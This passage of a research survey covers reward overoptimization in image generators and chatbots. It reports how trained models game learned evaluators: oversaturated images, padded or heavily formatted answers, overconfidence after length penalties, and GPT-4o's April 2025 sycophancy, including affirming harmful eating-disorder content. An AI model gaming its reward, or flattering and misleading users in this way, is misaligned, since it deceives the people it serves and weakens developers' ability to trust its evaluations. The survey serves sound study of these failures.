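Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, measured how other qualities changed as the aesthetic score rose. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 40 animal prompts and ran each method three times. They measured diversity as the average visual difference between pairs of pictures, as estimated by a neural network. They also used ImageReward, an evaluator trained on human preferences that takes the prompt into account. The training did not optimize the ImageReward score, so a fall in it may mean the pictures became worse in ways the aesthetic predictor doesn't detect.

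| Method | Aesthetic score | Diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV with a KL penalty | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAS, search without tuning | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |

DDPO and DRaFT raised the aesthetic score by 1.4 and 1.8 points respectively, and both lost more than a quarter of the diversity. These results come from the last saved version before the pictures clearly collapsed, so further training would have done more damage. The fall in ImageReward is less certain because some runs evidently went much worse than others. The standard deviation across the three DDPO runs was 1.01, which is larger than the fall itself, and for DRaFT it was 0.64.

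Lee and colleagues propose DAV, a method that alternates between searching and imitating. In the search phase, the program tries several candidates at each denoising step and favours those likely to lead to a high score. In the imitation phase, it trains the generator to reproduce the pictures the search found. Training heavily penalises the generator for giving any of those pictures a very low probability, so it has to cover them all. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not require this, so the generator can settle on one kind of picture that scores well.

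DAV reached the highest aesthetic score of the tuned generators and kept its ImageReward at about the original level, although it still lost some diversity. DAS, an earlier method that searches without changing the generator, matched DRaFT's aesthetic score of 7.22 with no loss of diversity, so a score that high doesn't require near-identical pictures. But searching takes extra computation for every picture.

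ImageReward is also a learned evaluator, and it may share some of the aesthetic predictor's errors. Black and colleagues had done the reverse, training a generator on ImageReward and checking it with the aesthetic predictor. For one of four prompts, "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall before ImageReward had scored 25,000 pictures. They judged the overoptimization mild.

### Four reward settings for Janus-Pro

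Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared several kinds of reward on the same generator. They used Janus-Pro, which, unlike Stable Diffusion, builds a picture piece by piece in much the way a language model builds a sentence. They trained a version with 1 billion parameters for about 3,000 steps under each of four settings:

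- **HPS**, the human preference score described above.
- **GDino**, an object detector that checks whether the things named in the prompt are in the picture.
- **ORM**, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.
- **HPS and GDino together.**

Each training setup produced a recognizable look. Training with HPS gave vivid backgrounds and striking colours, which became oversaturated and unrealistic. Training with GDino or ORM gave simpler, less varied and less realistic scenes, with the requested objects in the middle. Combining HPS and GDino produced steadier gains, but the pictures were still oversaturated.

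Training with GDino or ORM raised the score used for training while measures of aesthetic quality fell. With HPS, the aesthetic score rose, but measures of whether the picture contained the right objects fell, and the scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Scores from three other evaluators not used in training did not improve consistently under any setting.

Pictures from all four settings contained structural errors, or artifacts, such as bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues suspected that none of the evaluators penalized such errors reliably. To check, they collected 202 pairs of pictures, each pair sharing a prompt. Human annotators had found artifacts in only one picture of each pair. An evaluator was right if it gave the clean picture the higher score.

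| Evaluator | Right | Tied | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| UnifiedReward (quality and match to prompt) | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

The aesthetic score was right on only 42% of the pairs. Random guessing would do that badly about once in 100 attempts, so the result is probably not due to chance. The artifacts themselves may not raise the score, since the two pictures in a pair could differ in other ways that affect it, such as colour. Either way, training to increase the score would often favour the flawed picture.

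GDino and ORM have a different weakness. They gave both pictures the same score in about 70% of pairs, and when the scores differed, they were right about three times in four. An evaluator like this rarely rewards artifacts, but it usually doesn't penalize them either. If distorting an object makes it easier to detect, the score does not discourage the distortion.

ArtifactReward, the last row of the table, is the evaluator that Hong and colleagues built to fill this gap. They started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answers questions about pictures, and a simple question about whether the picture contained unrealistic artifacts. A program then repeatedly rewrote the question based on mistakes on about 200 labelled pictures. The final version mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic styles. The score is the model's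 probability of answering "no" divided by its combined probability of answering "yes" or "no".

Counting ties as half, ArtifactReward was right on 80% of the pairs. That figure would be too generous if any of the pictures used to improve the question were also in the test. A better test is whether training with it improves new pictures. For this, Hong and colleagues used WISE, a benchmark of prompts that need some general knowledge. One prompt asks for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, and the picture should show mooncakes. GPT-4o rated each picture for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. These are the results for HPS, including those for a larger version of Janus-Pro with 7 billion parameters:

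| Generator and training | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, untrained | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| 1 billion, HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| 1 billion, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| 7 billion, untrained | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| 7 billion, HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| 7 billion, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

("Untrained" here means without the extra reinforcement learning.)

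Training with HPS alone improved all three of the smaller generator's ratings, including realism. Its pictures had oversaturated colours and artifacts, but GPT-4o still rated them above the weak original model's. The larger generator was better to begin with, and HPS raised its aesthetic rating but made its pictures less realistic and slightly less faithful to the prompt. That is closer to overoptimization as Gao and colleagues defined it. The same flawed evaluator can apparently improve a weak generator but make a stronger one worse.

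Adding ArtifactReward improved realism in every setting and for both sizes of generator. It also helped T2I-R1, an existing training method that already combined several evaluators. The aesthetic rating usually fell, which Hong and colleagues attributed to less exaggerated colour. GPT-4o's ratings may be biased toward strong colour, as HPS's are. If so, part of the fall doesn't mean the images got worse. The benchmark results can't show whether this is the case because they include no human ratings.

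### Whether the evaluator or the maximizing is to blame

Clark and colleagues blamed the near-identical pictures on flaws in the evaluators. They thought fast methods such as DRaFT could help developers find and correct them. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) reject this explanation in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, arguing that collapse follows from trying to maximize the average score, whatever the evaluator is like.

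Suppose, for example, that a generator can draw three pictures of a dog, which score 7.0, 6.9 and 6.8, and draws each a third of the time. Its average score is 6.9. Drawing the first picture more often at the expense of the others raises the average, which reaches its maximum of 7.0 only when the generator draws the first picture every time. That raises the average by just 0.1 points and eliminates all variety.

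Jena and colleagues prove in general that, for a generator that could adopt any probability distribution, the distribution with the highest average score puts all its probability on the highest-scoring picture. If several pictures tie for the top score, any mixture of them is equally good, but an exact tie is unlikely. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it would hold even for an evaluator that agreed perfectly with people.

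The proof also explains why switching off parts of the predictor at random didn't help. Over many steps, training optimizes the generator for the average score from all the randomly reduced predictors, and that average is also a fixed score with its own highest-scoring picture.

A KL penalty of strength λ changes the best solution, making each picture's probability proportional to its original probability multiplied by exp(score/λ). In the dog example, the three pictures have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% when λ = 0.1, and 37%, 33% and 30% when λ = 1.

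A user study supports the claim that collapse has causes besides the evaluator. Jena and colleagues combined a DRaFT-tuned generator with the original one. The original controlled the early denoising steps, which settle the overall composition, and the tuned generator gradually took over for the later steps, which add detail. Thirty-six people cast more than 1,500 votes comparing these pictures with those from DRaFT alone. They generally preferred the combined method for both diversity and quality, even though the evaluator was the same in both cases.

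However, the proof explains only why the pictures became alike, not why the one that remains is ugly or false. Even if an evaluator matched people's judgements perfectly, the generator would draw the same excellent dog every time. Errors in the evaluators explain the oversaturated colours, extra limbs and numbers written above turtles. Part of the disagreement is about terminology, because Jena and colleagues use "reward hacking" to mean the loss of diversity itself.

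The evaluator also affects how far the collapse goes. The proof predicts one picture for each prompt when the evaluator takes the prompt into account. The LAION predictor ignores the prompt, so a single picture could score highest for every prompt, and a generator trained long enough could end up drawing the same animal whichever one the prompt names. This is a deficiency in the reward, as Clark and colleagues claimed.

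Both kinds of evaluator score one picture at a time, so they can't measure variety, which is a property of a whole set. The proof doesn't cover rewards for sets of pictures, because the value of each picture would depend on the others. Clark and colleagues tried a reward of this kind, for diversity. It prevented some of the collapse, but the pictures weren't good, so measuring the right kind of variety is a further problem.

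### The "AI look" in released generators

People often complain that generated pictures have an "AI look", a glossy, smooth and oversaturated style. The experiments above produced a similar style in purpose-built tests, mostly with small or old generators. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, studied the AI look in FLUX.1-dev, a larger generator that Black Forest Labs released in 2024.

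Shen and colleagues, most of them at Tencent, list biases in three popular evaluators. Optimizing for HPSv2 tends to produce reddish pictures, while PickScore gives higher scores to purple pictures and ImageReward to pictures with overexposed areas. They add that evaluators of this type tend to give high scores to smooth pictures with little detail. By their account, the developers of FLUX.1 Krea, a 2025 version of the generator, had also found that existing evaluators favoured pictures with little aesthetic complexity.

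They then tuned FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1, an updated version of HPSv2, and asked people to rate the results. Ten trained annotators and three experts took part, and five annotators rated the picture for each of 500 prompts. The table gives the percentage of ratings that were "excellent", the highest of four grades.

| Training method | HPSv2.1 score | Excellent realism | Excellent aesthetics | Excellent overall |
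|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT | 0.296 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% |

ReFL is an earlier gradient method, DanceGRPO uses reinforcement learning, and Shen and colleagues developed Direct-Align and SRPO. ReFL, DRaFT, DanceGRPO and Direct-Align all raised the HPSv2.1 score, but people rated fewer pictures excellent overall than before tuning. Three of these methods also reduced the share of pictures rated excellent for realism, while DRaFT hardly changed it. These human ratings are direct evidence that a higher proxy score can go with worse pictures, even in a fairly strong generator.

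SRPO used the same evaluator, HPSv2.1, and left the score unchanged, but it produced far better ratings. It scores each picture twice, once with a phrase for a wanted quality added to the prompt, such as "realistic photo", and once with a phrase for an unwanted one. Training then raises the difference between the two scores. If a red tint adds the same amount to both, the generator gains nothing from it. Much of the harm therefore came from how the other methods used the evaluator's score. HPSv2.1 contained useful information about realism, but its overall score also rewarded certain colours and textures.

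The size of the improvement needs some caution, because SRPO aimed at realism, one of the qualities the annotators rated, and Shen and colleagues wrote their own versions of ReFL and DRaFT for the comparison. The learned evaluators were also trained on inconsistent judgements. Annotators agreed with each other only 59.7% of the time for the data behind HPSv2 and 65.7% for ImageReward, compared with about 73% for the InstructGPT rankings.

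It's harder to say how much of the "AI look" in released generators comes from learned evaluators. FLUX.1-dev received few excellent ratings for realism before any of this tuning, so these training runs can't have caused the problem. But an evaluator can also influence a generator earlier, through the choice of training pictures. Clark and colleagues note that developers commonly fine-tune generators on selected collections such as LAION Aesthetics, which LAION assembled using its predictor's scores. A generator that learns from those pictures will tend to reproduce whatever the predictor scores highly, even if nobody optimizes it against the predictor directly. None of these experiments measured the size of that effect or tested a generator released in 2026.

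## Longer and more heavily formatted answers in chatbot training

Training a chatbot with a reward model usually makes its answers longer and adds lists and bold text. Length is easier to measure than an "AI look", so researchers can trace the increase in length from people's original comparisons through to the finished policy. People mildly prefer longer answers in these comparisons. The reward model learns a stronger preference for length than people have, and the policy exploits it by writing longer answers.

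### From a mild preference to long answers

Preference data often favors longer answers only slightly. In the comparisons that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, the chosen answers average 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that preferred answers were 5% longer in a set of dialogues and 8% longer in a set of summaries. The gap was wider on LMArena, a website where users vote between the answers of two unnamed chatbots. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) report in *From Lists to Emojis* that winning answers there averaged 192 words and losing ones 160.

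Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, counted how often the longer of two answers was preferred in three datasets. The rate was 55.7% in WebGPT, which records people's choices between answers to general questions. It was 59.6% for answers from the Stack Exchange websites, where upvotes determined the preference, and 63.1% in RLCD, a set of conversations with machine-made answers and labels.

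The reward models trained on these datasets depended much more strongly on length. For each prompt, a policy wrote eight answers, and the researchers calculated the correlation between length and score within each set. The correlation averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for RLCD, where 1 would mean the score rose exactly in line with length. The WebGPT reward model picked the preferred answer in 61.5% of comparisons, only six percentage points above the result of always choosing the longer answer.

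The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain how a weak preference can produce such a strong correlation. If the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time, a model that uses only length should score it ln(0.557/0.443), or 0.23 points, higher. This small difference can still decide which answer scores highest if other features change the score even less. Singhal and colleagues found signs of this when they tracked the score gaps during training. For most comparisons the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. Large gaps mostly favoured the longer answer, even when people had chosen the shorter one.

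A more direct test is to exaggerate one feature of an answer while changing the content as little as possible. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to do this for length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggeration, while a reward model scored it higher. The average correlation across the five features between having more of the feature and winning the comparison was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model.

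### What a length-only reward achieved in 2023

Singhal and colleagues also measured how much of the improvement in reward came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. They then grouped the answers from before and after training by length, with each group covering a range of 20 tokens (words or parts of words). If training had improved the answers in other ways, the average reward should have risen within each group too.

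| Dataset | Tokens before | Tokens after | Total gain in score | Gain at equal length | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The WebGPT figure is uncertain because hardly any answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the lengths overlapped more and the share rose to 15%, which is still small. The Stack Exchange answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy could gain less by lengthening them.

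The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that only counts tokens:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

L is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT. A 78-token answer gets a reward of 0.5, and a 156-token answer gets the maximum of 1. Language models simulating human judges compared the trained policies' answers with answers from before training. Policies trained with the learned reward models won 58% of comparisons on WebGPT, 58% on Stack Exchange and 63% on RLCD, while those trained with the length formula won 56%, 59% and 64%. In these settings, the length formula worked about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons.

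The simulated judges may favour long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, training with the length formula produced answers averaging 118 tokens. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the original model raised the average to 141 tokens, yet those answers won only 48% of the time, so the training had evidently improved something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition and other odd ways of filling space, which left more detailed description as the easiest way to write more.

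They tried several remedies, and none worked on every dataset. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward often stopped the policy from improving at all. Balancing the comparisons so that longer and shorter answers won equally often helped on Stack Exchange, where answers shrank to 148 tokens and the judges preferred them to those from standard training 57% of the time. But balancing cut the WebGPT reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, and the RLCD reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length.

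### Answers that doubled in length in 2026

Reward models have improved much since 2023, but training can still lengthen answers sharply. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models against a well-regarded reward model of 8 billion parameters, using real users' prompts from LMArena. Their standard method was GRPO, in which the model being trained writes a group of answers to each prompt and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They also tried a correction called group relative reward rescaling (GR³).

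| Model and training | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, standard | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, standard | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

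On Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, standard training doubled the length of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With the correction, they stayed at 1,178 tokens and scored slightly higher, so the extra length did not improve the score. On AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark, the smaller model's answers became 2.7 times as long and its score fell below the starting level.

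The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for each token from the reward. This gives the policy a second way to raise its reward, because it can cut words whether or not the answer stays good. In one of the researchers' tests, the policy did this at every penalty strength they tried, and its answers got worse. GR³ divides the reward instead:

new reward = R / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

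R is the original reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and α, here 0.33, sets the strength of the correction. A very good answer with R = 0.9 would have a new reward of 0.68 at average length and 0.77 at half that length, a gain of about 0.10. For a poor answer with R = 0.1, halving the length would add only 0.01. Because the correction divides the reward, brevity mainly benefits good answers, whereas subtracting a length penalty would give both answers the same gain.

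Comparing each answer with its own group removes the need for a fixed limit. If a question needs a long explanation, most answers will be long and none will lose much relative to the others. To set α, Li and colleagues considered an imaginary answer of average length with the highest reward in the group. They chose the largest α that almost always kept this answer above the group's average after rescaling. A much stronger correction, with α = 1, shortened the answers further but lost most of the improvement in quality.

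Length can also grow without a learned evaluator. The same researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using a program to check the final answers. On the MATH500 benchmark, standard training raised the average length from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens and left accuracy at 92.1%. With GR³, the model averaged 1,764 tokens and got 94.0% right. A program that checks only the final answer can't be biased towards long answers, so some of the growth in chat answers may also come from the training method rather than the reward model.

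### Lists, bold text, emojis and exclamation marks

Zhang and colleagues measured formatting biases by taking answers that contained a feature and removing only that feature. With 200 pairs for each feature, they recorded how often an evaluator chose the formatted version. An unbiased evaluator would choose it about half the time. These are their results for four evaluators from 2024:

| Evaluator | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark |
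|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% |
| Skywork-Critic (8B) | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX (8B) | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% |
| ArmoRM (8B) | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% |

All four strongly favoured bold text, but their preferences on emojis differed. Training against Skywork-Critic would reward a policy for adding emojis, while training against FsfairX would reward it for leaving them out. LMArena voters also favoured answers with bold text, lists and exclamation marks, though less strongly than GPT-4 did, and showed no such preference for emojis.

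Very little data can give a reward model a formatting bias. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on about 70,000 comparisons from which they had removed all lists, and it chose the version with a list 51% of the time. When comparisons in which the list always won made up 0.7% of the data, it chose the list 77.5% of the time. The same proportion of comparisons favoring bold text raised its choice of bold from 57.5% to 88%. Policies trained against the biased models used more lists and bold text. The increase was greatest when the reward model kept scoring new answers during training, because the policy could build on each small gain.

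Researchers now often use RM-Bench to measure reward models on answers with known errors. It pairs a correct answer with a wrong one and presents each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on a popular set of comparisons and tested it on RM-Bench. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested others, including INF, a 70-billion-parameter model that led a major ranking of reward models in late 2025.

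| Reward model | Correct answer has the richer style | Same style | Wrong answer has the richer style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 (9B), reweighted data | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| INF (70B) | 92.8% | 79.7% | 52.4% |

The content is the same in every column, so the differences come from style. When the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted, the Gemma model did worse than guessing, and even the 70-billion-parameter model was right only about half the time.

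The second row shows an attempt to fix this without new data. Wang, Donoway and Murfet estimated how giving more weight to each training comparison would change the model's errors in each column, then retrained the model with weights chosen to reduce its reliance on style. Accuracy rose by 14 points where style had been misleading and fell by 14 points where style had helped, so overall accuracy barely changed. The change is still useful for training a policy, because a policy can easily add formatting to a wrong answer.

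Exclamation marks seem to mislead newer reward models as well. Shinoda and colleagues compared accuracy on questions where the better answer had more exclamation marks with accuracy on questions where it had fewer. FsfairX scored 91% on the first group and 71% on the second, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 98% and 91%. The two groups contain different questions, so some of the gap may be due to a difference in difficulty. A similar comparison for bold text is of little use because apparently only a handful of its questions had a better answer with less bold text.

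In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on real LMArena votes, selecting cases in which the user had preferred the shorter answer and it had no more formatting than the other. The models agreed with the users in 20%, 23%, 34%, 36% and 51% of these cases. Even a perfect predictor of majority opinion would probably disagree with some of the selected votes, because people vote inconsistently and one user's choice may not match the majority's. But this problem affects all five models equally, so the spread from 20% to 51% shows that some depend on style much more than others.

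Reward models seem to detect formatting early in processing. *SteerRM* (2026) found features in the network's early layers that respond to the symbols for bold text, and the same features were useful for correcting several models. Shinoda and colleagues also found most of the units linked to length and formatting in early layers. Recognizing such cues takes much less computation than judging whether an answer is correct.

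### Correcting too far

Developers of recent reward models have tried to remove the length bias by choosing their training data carefully. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models on school mathematics problems to see whether this had worked. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length, and a padded version of the correct answer almost three times as long. An unbiased model should rank the padded answer above the wrong one as often as it does the shorter correct answer.

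None of the five did. An older model scored padded answers too highly. It could hardly tell correct answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it usually chose the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and often scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

Li and colleagues used one of the five reward models. Training against it doubled the length of chat answers, even though the newer models generally penalized padding in mathematics. Evidently, a developer can't use a bias measured on one kind of question to predict which way a policy will move on another.

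All five models also scored hedged answers lower. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, the models scored the unhedged one higher, although a reader would be better off with the warning.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Hedging takes words, so a penalty on length might also make a chatbot sound more certain. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this by training a Llama model of 3 billion parameters with GRPO and subtracting a length penalty from the reward:

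reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens/100

The experiment used three strengths of length penalty, λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four runs at each. At the highest setting, the penalty subtracted eight points for every extra 100 tokens. The tests used multiple-choice knowledge questions, open trivia questions and the model's own statements of confidence.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
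| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The third measure is the chance that the model states more confidence in a random correct answer than in a random wrong one, so 0.5 would mean its confidence carried no information about whether it was right. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate, and its confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. Its multiple-choice results did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused the change.

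Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias shifts the optimization to another feature that the reward model also scores highly. The evidence for a shift towards confidence is weaker than the evidence of harm, since stated confidence rose by only 0.04 while trivia accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. Shorter answers may also have left less room for working out the facts, which would lower accuracy without any such shift.

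A small calculation shows how substitution can happen. Suppose a reward model adds one point for each standard deviation of length and one for each standard deviation of confidence. Let ρ be the correlation between the two among the starting policy's answers. If both are normally distributed and the KL penalty has a strength of 1, optimization raises average confidence by 1 + ρ standard deviations, because making answers longer also changes how confident they are. If length is removed from the reward, confidence rises by 1 standard deviation, which is a larger increase than before when ρ is negative.

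| Correlation ρ in the starting policy | Rise in confidence before the correction | Rise after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| +0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

When length and confidence are negatively correlated, as when long answers contain more hedging, the pressure for length holds confidence down, so removing that pressure doubles the rise in confidence. The same correction makes the policy less overconfident when the correlation is positive. All three rows use the same reward model and correction, and differ only in the starting policy.

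Lamparth and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test answers. In the first, the correction improves the policy without side effects. In the second, it improves the policy but strengthens a different bias. In the third, it strengthens another bias without improving quality, and in the fourth, it removes something useful. No test of the reward model on those answers can distinguish the cases, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. Developers have to train policies with and without the correction and compare their quality and other habits, which distinguishes the cases if the developers measure the habit that changed.

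They also tested published corrections for length bias. One method estimates how the score varies with length across a whole dataset and subtracts the trend. Across five reward models, this cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n sampling compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts, four of the corrected models tended to give shorter answers higher scores. For three of those four, the new bias was stronger than the original.

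None of 30 published works on reducing such biases reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without creating another, though the fixes may well have worked. Twelve reported better policies, but without the necessary checks on other features.

A length penalty could also favour flattery, since flattering answers may be shorter. In advice to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, answers that endorsed the person's conduct were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. However, the training experiment found no significant increase in flattery.

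One way to reduce the risk is to correct several biases at once and then check the resulting policy. Liu and colleagues did this by adjusting the last layer of a reward model. For each new dataset, they chose corrections based on which features most affected the scores. Agreement with users on the LMArena cases rose by an average of 18 points, with gains of 7 to 36 points for individual models.

Policies trained with one of the corrected reward models produced less padding and flattery, and an independent language model rated the quality of their answers about the same.

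### Length and overoptimization without a reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. An answer's implied reward is a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio between its current probability and its probability before training. A small β lets the policy move further from its starting point.

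Park and colleagues found that DPO also exaggerates length. The preferred answers in their data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, but the trained policy's answers were about twice as long on average. Their correction adds α × (length of preferred answer − length of rejected answer) to the quantity that training maximizes. When the preferred answer is longer, this term already accounts for part of the preference, so the policy learns less from that pair than from one where the shorter answer is preferred. With GPT-4 as the judge, corrected policies won up to 20% more comparisons than uncorrected policies with the same average length.

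Rafailov and colleagues then asked whether a length correction would also prevent overoptimization. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the models moved further from their starting point, their win rates rose and then fell, much as in the experiments with reward models. When the constraint on this movement was loose, the models often did best after seeing a quarter of the data and then got worse.

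The length correction changed the curve for the 2.8-billion-parameter model but did not remove the decline, and may have made it worse, so length can't be the only feature these policies exploit. Length mattered most for weaker models, whose implied rewards followed it more closely. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the three methods.

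### Whether people want these answers

If people vote for long, formatted answers, a policy that writes them might just be giving people what they want, and for lists this is partly true. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. The reward models' preferences on structure also differed from people's in only about 15% of cases, the lowest rate for any feature tested, compared with more than half for vagueness and jargon.

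Zhang and colleagues point out that a policy can change its formatting far more easily than it can improve its content. Training will therefore exhaust the easy gains from formatting first, so even a real preference for an occasional list can lead to lists in every answer.

LMArena has tried to separate style from content. Since August 2024 it has offered a ranking with "style control", which adds the differences in style between two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

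P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B) + c × style difference)))

Here s is a chatbot's strength and c measures how much style affects votes. The style differences cover length, headings, lists and bold text, each with its own c. Fitting them all together estimates how the chatbots would rank if their answers had the same style. Length affected votes much more than the other features did. Some small models, such as GPT-4o mini, dropped in the style-controlled ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

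Style control relies on associations, so it can't distinguish padding from useful detail. If good chatbots write longer answers because they include more information, style control underrates them. It also doesn't correct for features it doesn't measure, such as emojis or a friendly tone.

Both limits mattered in April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models. Meta advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it second in the ranking. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had optimized for conversation, not to the version available for download. Users noticed that the experimental version wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis. LMArena published more than 2,000 of its contests and said style and tone had been an important factor. It also added the public version to the ranking, where it came 32nd. LMArena changed its submission rules and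 said Meta should have made the customization clearer.

People did prefer the experimental version when they voted, but each vote compared two answers to a single question, which doesn't show that they would want the same style in every conversation. Style alone may not explain the drop from second to 32nd, because the two versions may have differed in other ways. The experimental version still ranked fifth with style control, so length and formatting explain only part of its success. The rest could have come from better content or from the emojis and chatty tone that the controls left out.

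## Flattery and goblins, two rewarded habits in ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. A year later, the company explained why its newer models kept mentioning goblins. It linked both habits to rewards it had used in training. Users did approve of the flattery, at least at first, while the goblin mentions were an accidental result of the rewards.

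### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

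Researchers call the problem sycophancy, which means telling people what pleases them rather than what is accurate or good for them. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

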